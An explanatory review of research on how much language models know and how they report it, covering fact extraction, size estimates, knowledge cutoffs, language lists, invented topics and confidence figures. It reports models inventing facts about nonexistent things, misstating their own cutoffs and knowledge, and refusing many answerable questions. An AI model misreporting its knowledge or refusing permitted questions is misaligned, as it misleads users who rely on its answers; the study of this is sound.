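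Repeated runs also produced different lists, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. For Babylon, the number of entities stayed fairly stable, at about 1,670 with a standard deviation of 202. The researchers measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of names in both lists by the number in at least one of them. Counting only exact matches, the average overlap was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the share index.

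Two lists of 1,670 names with an overlap of 0.33 share about 830 names and contain about 2,510 distinct names in total. A second run would therefore raise the count by half, and a third would raise it further. Some of the increase comes from differences in wording, since "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" count as different names. When Giordano and Razniewski also accepted names with nearly the same meaning, 58% of the entities in one run had a match in another. Agreement was highest for well-known entities and lowest for those not listed in Wikidata, which are also the most likely to be invented.

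### How much of the known record a model states

Extraction alone cannot show what a model has left out. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, therefore collected a reference text for each entity, made up of its Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. They used the same kind of prompt as before, in effect "tell me everything you know", and measured precision, the share of the model's triples that the reference text supports, and recall, the share of the facts in the reference text that the model states.

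They tested 20 models in September and October 2026 on a random sample of 500 entities. No model's recall exceeded 35%.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% |

Neither column is exact. The reference texts are incomplete, since 20 documents contained only 41% of the information in 200. A true statement may therefore count against a model because the reference text omits it. The judge was another language model, which agreed with human judges 83% of the time.

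A larger problem with counting knowledge is that the same model states more or less depending on its settings. Raising the setting for how much Claude Opus 4.6 reasons before it answers from low to high increased its recall from 17.2% to 30.6% and lowered its precision from 70.8% to 54.2%. The model returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 entities at the low setting and for 15 at the high setting. Its parameters did not change, so the additional correct statements cannot come from additional stored knowledge.

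The total also depends on the number of facts suggested in the prompt. The standard version suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for larger numbers, recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4%, while precision fell from 65.9% to between 52% and 55%.

GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, more than in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it less likely to answer about individuals. They also asked about 100 things that do not exist, such as a "Milan Flying Public Transport System". They instructed the models to return an empty list for any subject they didn't know, but GPT-5.4 returned statements for 22 of the 100, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. Counting a model's statements without checking them would include these invented ones.

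Larger models generally did better. Among the ten models with published sizes, the combined score for precision and recall rose with the logarithm of parameter count (correlation 0.85). One exception was Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but scored below a Gemma model with 12 billion.

### Estimating size from graded questions

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI, estimates models' undisclosed parameter counts from their answers to factual questions. The paper has two versions with very different results, and outside researchers have published a correction of the first.

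The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, and a very hard one asks which river a minor stream in northern Russia flows into. Many of the hard questions ask for the founding year of an institution or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li assigned questions to tiers using six reference models, ordered from weakest to strongest. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Questions that none of the six can answer form the seventh tier.

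In the first version, from spring 2026, a right answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Li averaged the scores within each tier and then across the tiers. Using 89 models with published parameter counts, he fitted a straight line

A = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀ N

where A is the overall score and N the number of parameters in billions. Size accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, which gives log₁₀ N = (0.719 − 0.132) / 0.147 = 3.99. N is then about 9,800 billion, and without rounding the result is the 9.7 trillion that the paper reported. Its 90% interval ran from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

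Small changes in the score change the estimate a lot, because the formula gives the logarithm of the size. An increase of 4.4 points out of 100 doubles the estimate. The largest model that Li used to fit the line had 1.6 trillion parameters, so the figure for GPT-5.5 also assumed that the line continues to six times that size. For models of known size, half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.6, but some were far off. A Nemotron model with 70 billion parameters was estimated at about 490 billion.

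### What was wrong with the first version

On the online forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence published an attempt to reproduce these results from Li's code. They found that the code replaced a model's score in a tier with zero if the score was negative, although the paper said it did not.

Suppose a small model answers 10 questions in a hard tier correctly, gets 150 wrong and refuses 40. Its score is (10 − 150) / 200 = −0.70, but the code would have recorded 0. This mainly benefited small models, which guess more often when they don't know the answer.

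| Average score | With the floor at zero | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Models under 1 billion parameters | 0.05 | −0.39 |
| Models over 500 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The floor flattened the line by raising its lower end far more than its upper end. Ten times as many parameters added about 15 points to a score with the floor and about 28 without it. On a flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in size, so ten additional points multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 with the floor but only by 2.3 without it. The models at the top of the ranking therefore looked much larger than they would have without the floor.

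Benjamin and Lawrence also found that many questions had more than one defensible answer. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson. Another gave the computer scientist Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, but his most cited work is about databases, so a model that answered "databases" lost a point. They flagged 86 of the 345 questions about researchers and 45 of the 557 from Wikidata. Most were in the harder tiers, which separate the largest models from one another.

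Without the floor and the 131 flagged questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 4.0 to 1.1 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence think the size of these changes shows how unreliable the estimates are, and they did not offer the lower figures as the true sizes.

### The revised version

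Li accepted the criticism and revised the paper in July 2026. Wrong answers now score zero, the same as refusals, so no score can be negative and a floor has no effect. He removed unclear questions, which left 1,311, and fitted the line to 93 models. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters.

| Calculation | Score for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Questions | GPT-5.5, trillions of parameters | 90% interval |
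|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | −1 | yes | 1,400 | 9.7 | 3.2 to 28.7 |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | −1 | no | 1,269 | 1.5 | 0.26 to 8.3 |
| Revised version | 0 | no effect | 1,311 | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |

To isolate the effect of the floor, Li also applied the old penalty to the new data. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 4.9 trillion with the floor and 1.5 trillion without it. The questions and reference models had also changed, so the 4.9 trillion figure is not a correction of the original 9.7 trillion.

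The old scoring also understated what some models knew. In the first version, almost every model scored zero in the hardest tier, and the paper treated this as a limit no current model could pass. Under the new scoring, the best models answer between a fifth and just over a quarter of those questions correctly.

Dropping the penalty for wrong answers makes the method simpler, but it also makes models that decline to answer when in doubt look smaller than models that guess. The revised version estimates GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.54 trillion. Scoring the same models with a penalty of 2 points for each wrong answer reverses the order, with GPT-4.1 at 1.3 trillion and Claude Opus 4.7 at 1.5 trillion.

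Refusals can also make a newer model appear to know less than an older one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet. Li thinks Sonnet 4 probably still knows many of the answers, but the test cannot confirm this.

One result of the first version survived the criticism. Li found that scores on obscure facts did not rise between 2023 and 2026 for models of a given size, and Benjamin and Lawrence found the same when they repeated the analysis in several ways. Scores should have risen by about 1.2 points a month if newer models could match much larger, older ones on obscure facts, as they do on reasoning tests. The lack of an increase fits the idea that facts take up space in a model that better training methods can't save. It also supports using such a test to compare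 models, although it doesn't make the size estimate for any single model precise.

### Which statements about size hold up

The easiest claim to defend about how much a model knows is its score on a specific set of questions. GPT-5.5 averaged 82.6% across the seven tiers of the revised test, and anyone with the questions and access to the model can check that. But nobody can use that score to estimate how many facts the model knows in total. A polling firm can estimate how many voters support a party because it knows roughly how many voters there are and can draw a random sample of them. There is no list of all facts to sample from, and a test's questions can lean heavily towards one subject. In the three hardest tiers of the original test, 43% of the questions were about computer scientists.

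The result of an extraction run is also defensible if it is stated with the procedure. One can say that GPT-4.1 produced 100 million triples in ten layers from a single starting name, and that about three quarters of a sample were true. It does not follow that GPT-4.1 knows 75 million facts, because another run, a different prompt or a deeper search would add more, and merging duplicates would remove some.

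If a model's parameter count is published, it is reasonable to give an upper bound on the number of facts it can store, as long as the bits per parameter and per fact are stated as assumptions. Such a bound can show that a claim is false. For example, a model with a billion parameters could hold at most 180 million facts, assuming 3.6 bits per parameter and 20 bits per fact, so if its output put the number at 1.2 billion, that figure would be far too high.

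An upper bound is much less informative for the largest models. If GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters, its maximum under the assumptions in the table above is between 75 billion and 2.7 trillion facts. A claim to know 1.2 billion facts is far below even the lower figure and far above the 75 million or so true triples from GPT-4.1. Neither method can rule out 1.2 billion for a model of that size or give any reason to prefer it to 300 million or 20 billion.

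## What models say about the dates, languages and topics they cover

Anyone can test whether a model knows about events up to June 2024, writes Welsh or answers biology questions correctly, whereas nobody has an answer key for a claim to know 1.2 billion facts. Researchers have compared models' claims about dates, languages and topics with the results of such tests. They found that models claimed knowledge they lacked and denied knowledge they had, and that rewording a question often changed the answer.

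### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

A model's declared cutoff is a single date, but its training text comes from many years and many sources. A model with a declared cutoff in 2023 may have learned tax law mostly from pages written in 2022. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced the effective cutoff, a separate date for each source. For Wikipedia, it is the date of the article versions that best match what the model learned.

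To find it, they collected about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited articles, with a separate version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each version's perplexity, which is low if the model finds the text easy to predict. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. Text that appeared often in a model's training data tends to have low perplexity. Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexities for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

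The method worked on models whose training data is public. Three families of models were trained on a collection that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and their perplexity was lowest for that month. For newer models, the result was often years too early. RedPajama, an open model from 2023, was trained on data that includes a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet its effective cutoff fell in 2019.

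Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that new web crawls contain a lot of old text, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. They also found that the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can remain and together outweigh the newest one.

The month of lowest perplexity is therefore a poor guide to when the training data as a whole ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found an average gap of 2.7 years between the two dates for 13 models without post-training. Much of this gap is expected, since Cheng and colleagues set out to find which version of a source a model learned best, not the date of the newest document in its training data.

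Verb tense gave a closer estimate of when the training data ends. A model is likely to continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. On average, that year was within ten months of the end of the training data.

The researchers also asked models directly what year it was and found that, after fine-tuning, the answers depended on the years in the fine-tuning examples. Before post-training, OLMo2, a one-billion-parameter model, gave years with a standard deviation of 15 across ten phrasings of the question. After fine-tuning, it answered all ten with 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers moved every year in those examples forward by 200, the model gave the current year as 2223, while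 its verb tenses still pointed to 2022.

A model can therefore state the same date every time even if that date is unrelated to what it learned in pre-training. The experiment was about the current year, and nobody has repeated it with knowledge cutoffs. But if a model learns its stated cutoff the same way, its answer will only be as accurate as the developer's examples.

### Stated cutoffs compared with tests

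Calculating perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which rules out most closed models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary questions instead, so it could test closed models too. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, and the researchers kept the 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the reported event. One such question is about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death.

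The language model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer. The researchers ordered the scores by event date, and an algorithm divided them into periods with different average scores. The algorithm adds a dividing point only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty, so a few lucky guesses do not create a boundary. A sharp drop between two periods suggests that the training data ends or becomes much thinner there.

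The table compares the measured drops with the cutoff each model gave when asked and the one its developer declared.

| Model | Stated by the model | Declared by the developer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Grok-3 | October 2023 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
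| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | April 2025 | July 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

Most of the stated cutoffs that were far off were too early. Of the 34 models for which the algorithm found a boundary, ten gave a cutoff more than a year before their last measured drop, and none gave one more than about nine months after it.

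OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, which was two years too early. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its training made it very cautious about claiming knowledge, or that it is bad at assessing itself. A simpler possibility is that it repeated the date from text about GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI declared the same cutoff. Its answers did not follow the cutoff it stated, since it declined only 6% of the questions about events up to September 2023.

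The developer's declared cutoff was also an unreliable guide to what this model knew. The model's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before that cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. The second drop is close to Claude Sonnet 4's declared cutoff, but a user who knew only that date would not expect weaker answers about the two years before it.

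The score can drop even when a model knows the answers, because a refusal does not match the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its second drop. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about events after a certain date, the test will show a boundary there even if the model has learned about later events.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, which has a declared cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt putting its cutoff in November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on November 15 in San Francisco. The researchers point out that the model may have guessed, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. But its first answer clearly depended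 on the cutoff it attributed to itself, as well as on what it knew.

Paleka and colleagues also warn that a declared cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model has seen no later data. The cutoff may cover only the pre-training data, while the ratings and examples used in post-training come from later months. A model's release date is the only strict limit on what its parameters can contain.

### Claims to know particular facts

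A single cutoff date is weak evidence of whether a model recognises which facts it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this recognition with 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, the share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. They were interested in backtesting (checking a forecasting method on past events), which is worthless if the model already knows what happened.

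In the first task, the model must pick the correct value from four options, or from three for interest-rate decisions. In the second, each value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value", so the model's choice shows both its answer and whether it claims to know it.

To find the quarter in which knowledge ends, the researchers compared a model's accuracy B on facts from 2015 to 2020 with the accuracy C that it could reach by chance, about 27%. They set the threshold halfway between the two:

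T = C + ½ × (B − C)

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold. The threshold would be 47% for a model that was right 67% of the time about 2015 to 2020. Its claims to knowledge end in the last quarter for which it claims to know facts at least half as often as it did for 2015 to 2020.

Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. When asked for its cutoff, it gave December 2023, the same date its developer Meta gives. GPT-5's knowledge and claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, and the cutoff it stated was only a month later than the one OpenAI declares. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, claims ended one quarter after knowledge, though GPT-4o's result is sensitive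 to the threshold used, and a lower one widened its gap to six quarters.

The news questions gave a much later boundary for Llama 3.3 70B, September 2023. Both results can be right, because a model's knowledge of the news can extend two years past its knowledge of financial statistics, so no single cutoff date describes both. A major news event appears in thousands of articles, while far fewer pages give the exact value of an exchange rate in a particular month.

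Qian and colleagues conclude that most leading models know more than they claim. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts but claimed to know only 38%. The actual difference is smaller, because the 76% leaves out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, while the 38% includes them. Some of the right answers are also lucky guesses.

Both can be corrected approximately from the study's results. GPT-5 claimed to know roughly 45% of the 1,340 facts on which the 76% is based. If a model either knows a value or guesses it with a 27% chance of success, the share it knows is (0.76 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.67.

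| Model | Right answers | Known, after allowing for guesses | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 52% |

After these corrections, GPT-5 still claims to know too little, and Llama 3.3 70B claims to know more than twice as much as it does. The other two models claim about the right amount in total, but they are often wrong about which facts they know. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 65% of the facts it claimed to know and 48% of those it said it did not know. If its claims had been accurate, the first figure would have been close to 100% and the second close to chance.

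GPT-5's denials were concentrated in questions about share prices. It picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. Asked for Intel's closing price in January 2021, it chose "I do not know" and then guessed $55.51, which was correct. Such denials are misleading in a backtest because they make a remembered price look like a forecast. However, someone who could recognise a price among four options but not recall it to the cent might honestly say that they did not know it.

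The wording of the question affected how often models claimed to know a fact much more than it affected their accuracy. When asked to predict the outcome, with "I already know the outcome" as an option, Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know 63% of the facts, compared with 48% when asked to recall them. The researchers then told the models to answer as if it were the end of the month before each event. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero and GPT-5's from 39% to 1%, while the accuracy of each changed by at most one point. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know more facts under this instruction.

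### Lists of supported languages

Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) report in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* that no major developer publishes a complete list of the languages its models support. They therefore compared five models' claims about which languages they support with what the models wrote.

Researchers asked each model, in 20 different English wordings, to list the languages it supports. Some wordings were direct requests, and others described a situation, such as a company that needed the list for a purchase. For each list, the model then had to write a sentence in every language it had named. GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text, checked whether each sentence was in the right language. The researchers counted the languages that passed for at least one wording and those that passed for all 20.

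Each model was also asked, in a separate question, whether it could "write or speak" each language that had passed at least once. The last column gives the share of these languages for which the model answered yes.

| Model | On at least one list | Confirmed at least once | Confirmed for all 20 wordings | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 134 | 25 | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 140 | 33 | 88.9% |
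| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 134 | 1 | 64.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 7 | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 17 | 9 | 95.6% |

Llama 4 Maverick's lists varied most, from 1 language to 183. Its sentences confirmed 134 languages at least once, but only English passed for all 20 wordings. This last count cannot exceed the length of the shortest list, so a single answer that names one language limits it to one, even if the other 19 lists are identical. In a second comparison, three smaller models had no language that passed for all 20 wordings, partly because some of their replies contained no readable list.

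GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick gave the longest lists of languages, but they may have reproduced much of the international standard ISO 639-1 instead of describing their own coverage. The prompts asked for each language's ISO code, and the standard has two-letter codes for about 180 languages, which is close to the three models' totals.

GlotLID also makes mistakes. On 2,010 reference sentences in 201 languages, it gave the right code for 81% and no decision for 9%. Some of its apparent errors were only disagreements about dialects or scripts. A few of the languages that failed the check may therefore have failed because GlotLID misidentified them. On the other hand, a language that appeared on many lists had many chances to pass at least once.

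Above all, passing the check does not show proficiency, because someone who had memorised one Hungarian sentence would pass the check for Hungarian. GlotLID does not test whether the sentence is grammatical or makes sense, or whether the model could understand a reply.

Mukherjee and colleagues gave the models longer tasks, most of them in 203 languages, and the ranking changed with the task. GPT-5.4 translated best, into and out of English, while Claude Opus 4.6 most often wrote working programs from instructions in other languages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which never listed more than 18 languages, was best at staying in the requested language when writing long texts in the languages with the least available data. The length of a model's list did not indicate its ability. The models seldom declined a task, although the instructions for several tasks allowed them to, and they gave poor answers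 far more often than they refused.

Some answers to the yes-or-no question instead understated what a model could do. Llama 4 Maverick answered no for more than a third of the languages in which it had already written a recognisable sentence. It also said that it could not write or speak Welsh, but correctly translated "Wyt ti'n byw yma?" as "Do you live here?"

The Welsh case is a weak example of the contradiction Mukherjee and colleagues see in it, because translating from Welsh requires reading it and the question was about writing and speaking. They note that a model with good Spanish and Portuguese might follow instructions in Mirandese, a related language of Portugal, but write it badly. Their example of GPT-5.4 appearing to deny knowing Tagalog is faulty, because the question contained the database code Q34057 instead of the language's name.

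### Knowing how much there is to recall

Topics are harder to test than languages, because a researcher has to know how much a model has learned about a topic before judging its answers. Prato and colleagues solved this by inventing the topics. They used software to write diaries for imaginary people. Each diary had one to eight entries, and each entry had one to eight details, such as the time of day. They fine-tuned small models on the entries and then gave them instructions such as "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order."

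Suppose Tom wrote five entries, each a separate training document. The instruction doesn't include the number of entries. A model can fail by stopping after three or by inventing a sixth. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, with no additions or mistakes.

Prato and colleagues argue that a model which regularly stops in the right place must know how much it knows about that person, because otherwise it would produce a random number of entries. Each number from one to eight was equally common, so a model that had memorised every entry but guessed how many to produce would be right about one time in eight.

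After being trained on entries from 32,000 diarists, the smallest of Google's Flan-T5 models answered 13% of the questions correctly, while a 125-million-parameter model from Meta's OPT series answered 92%. Flan-T5 had trouble gathering entries from separate documents and recognising when there were no more. Poor memory for the content does not explain the failure, because every Flan-T5 model came close to a perfect score when the researchers combined each person's entries into one document.

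Scale helped, but how much was needed depended on the type of model. With 8,000 diarists, small models from the OPT and Pythia series recalled an apparently random number of entries, while larger ones recalled the right number. Flan-T5 models began to improve only at 783 million parameters, and only on the two largest datasets. More diarists helped if the model was large enough. The 125-million-parameter OPT model kept improving up to 64,000 diarists, while one with 7 million parameters performed best with 4,000. The number of entries to recall made no noticeable difference, though no diary had more than eight.

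These results do not show that an assistant can say how much it knows about a topic like medieval history. The training data included the recall question and its correct answer for 90% of the diarists, so the models had practised stopping at the right point. The test used half of the other 10%, so the models had learned a skill and not just a set of answers, but nobody trains assistants this way for ordinary topics. The diary entries were also numbered, unlike most knowledge.

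The researchers also never asked the models to state the number of entries. A model that correctly stopped after Tom's fifth entry might still answer "eight" if asked how many he had written.

### Strong and weak subjects

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own scores in various subjects of the MMLU knowledge test. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers counted a model as 0 if it predicted the same score for every subject, because such predictions don't help anyone choose between subjects.

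The average score of other models predicted a model's results far better, with a correlation of 0.83. Mostly the same subjects are hard for different language models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable differences between subjects were specific to the individual model. A model could therefore do well here with hardly any knowledge of itself, as long as it knew which subjects are difficult for language models in general.

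The correlation rose to 0.29 when a model had to choose between two subjects instead of giving a figure for each, and to 0.43 when it could see the test questions. Models gave nearly the same ranking when asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when asked about themselves, but they predicted higher scores for themselves. For someone deciding whether to trust an assistant on chemistry, other models' published test results are a better guide than the assistant's description of its strengths.

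### Topics that do not exist

A model cannot know anything about a topic that does not exist, so a researcher does not need to check what was in the model's training data. Jung and Gonen (2026) created about 62,000 such topics for *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombining parts of real names. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and other combinations produced a film festival called "Melbourne Screams" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens from web pages, books and academic papers.

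They then asked 21 models about the remaining names. In some questions they asked whether the thing existed, and in others they assumed it did and asked what it meant, when it began or where it came from. They counted a reply as an error if the model answered instead of expressing doubt, asking for context or otherwise abstaining. The table gives the error rates for invented technical terms.

| Model | Whether it exists | What it means | When | Where |
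|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

When asked directly, gpt-oss-20b hardly ever said that an invented term existed, but it gave a place of origin for nearly three quarters of them. Asking a model whether it has heard of something before asking for details can therefore help, but it doesn't always. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong about invented events, works and places 29% of the time, both when asked whether they existed and when asked what they were.

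Larger models did not always make fewer errors. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the version with 8 billion. In the Qwen 3 series, errors mostly fell as the models grew to 14 billion parameters but rose again at 32 billion. Training that rewards guessing may cause some of this behaviour.

Some explanations of invented terms are not serious errors. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list, but levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could work out what the phrase would mean. Jung and Gonen partly account for this by counting a model as abstaining if it breaks down a phrase and offers a guess. Giving a date or place for something that never existed is a more serious error, because a reader could not work out those details from the name. Their search cannot prove that a name is new, because the name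 may appear in text outside the collection or may have come into use after 2023. Assistants with web search often do better, because a search for an invented name usually finds nothing.

A model could avoid all these errors by denying everything, so Jung and Gonen also asked about common things that do exist. Most of the models they compared abstained much more often on the invented names than on the real ones. But Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models of similar size, which made the fewest errors on invented names, also tended to abstain on real names more often than the other models did, so part of their good result comes from abstaining more in general.

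Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model had abstained. In 23 of them, the model then made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 replies contained something false or invented.

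## How a model produces a confidence figure

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the capital of Australia and how sure it is, and the assistant replies "Canberra, 90% sure". The model produces the figure the same way as the word "Canberra", one predicted token at a time, without a separate mechanism that measures the answer's reliability. The figure can still be informative, because the model generates it with the question and answer in the preceding text, and experiments on several models have found internal signals that raise or lower it.

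### Three signals about one answer

A researcher can judge how reliable an answer such as "Canberra" is by looking at the probability of its tokens, whether the model repeats it when asked again, or the confidence the model states.

The token probability is the probability the model assigns to a token as it starts its answer. It might give "Canberra" 0.85 and "Sydney" 0.10. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.68. Long answers get low products even when each token is likely, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. Both numbers depend on how the answer is worded, and different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George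 Washington, the first US president".

Confidence can also be estimated from how often a model gives the same answer. The researcher asks a question ten times at a temperature above zero, so that the output varies, and counts the replies that give the same answer in any wording. If eight replies name Canberra as Australia's capital, agreement is 80%. This method works even with closed models whose probabilities are hidden, but it takes ten queries instead of one, and a mistake that the model makes every time looks like certainty.

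Any assistant can state its confidence in an answer with only a few more tokens of output. After answering a question about Canberra, the model might give "95" a probability of 0.6 as the next token and "90" a probability of 0.3. It would then usually write "95", but neither probability is the chance that its answer about Canberra is correct.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared such signals in Google's small model Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated confidence at or near the maximum on 97.7% of the questions but answered 57% correctly.

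| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| How widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens | 0.701 |
| Share of ten answers that are right | 0.999 |

The 0.999 in the last row is weak evidence for answer agreement because Cacioli counted right answers, which requires the answer key. Without the key, one can only count matching answers, and a question the model always gets wrong in the same way would score as high as one it always gets right. On another 2,000 questions, the model was right all ten times on 963 and wrong all ten times on 729. The 0.999 therefore mainly shows that this model's results on a given question hardly vary between attempts.

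*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also reports the gap between the other two signals. On the same questions, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than average token probability, and it exceeded accuracy by even more. With one wording of the prompt, one of the models, Mistral 7B, almost never gave a readable confidence figure on three of the five datasets.

Token probability has less of an advantage over stated confidence in models that reason at length before they answer. Much of their uncertainty lies in the reasoning steps, so the probability of the final answer token captures only part of it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons on reasoning models.

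### Why the figures are high and round

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 whole numbers on the 0-to-100 confidence scale.

| Model | Most common figure | Share of answers with it | Share with one of the top three | Different figures used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
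| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 |

The favourite figure works partly as a default. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers to which it gave 100.

Figures such as 95% and 100% are far more common in ordinary text than 87%, so a model is more likely to produce them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites how often different numbers appear, people's rounding habits, and the way software splits numbers into tokens as reasons to test different answer scales. In Dai and Wang's tests, 77% of GPT-5.2's figures on a scale from 0 to 73 were multiples of five, compared with 94% on the usual scale. Only about 20% of the whole numbers from 0 to 73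 are multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3 30B gave a figure clearly outside the range in 21% of its answers. On a scale from 60 to 100, a model that understood 60 as "no confidence" should have spread its answers over the new range, but all six models' answers clustered closer to the top.

These results suggest that models fall back on familiar numbers. They don't prove that frequency in the training text is the cause, because Dai and Wang did not vary that text. Familiarity also cannot explain why models most often give 90, 95 and 100, when 10, 20 and 50 are just as round. The figures are high partly because the models answered 68% to 81% of the questions correctly, and post-training can raise the figures further.

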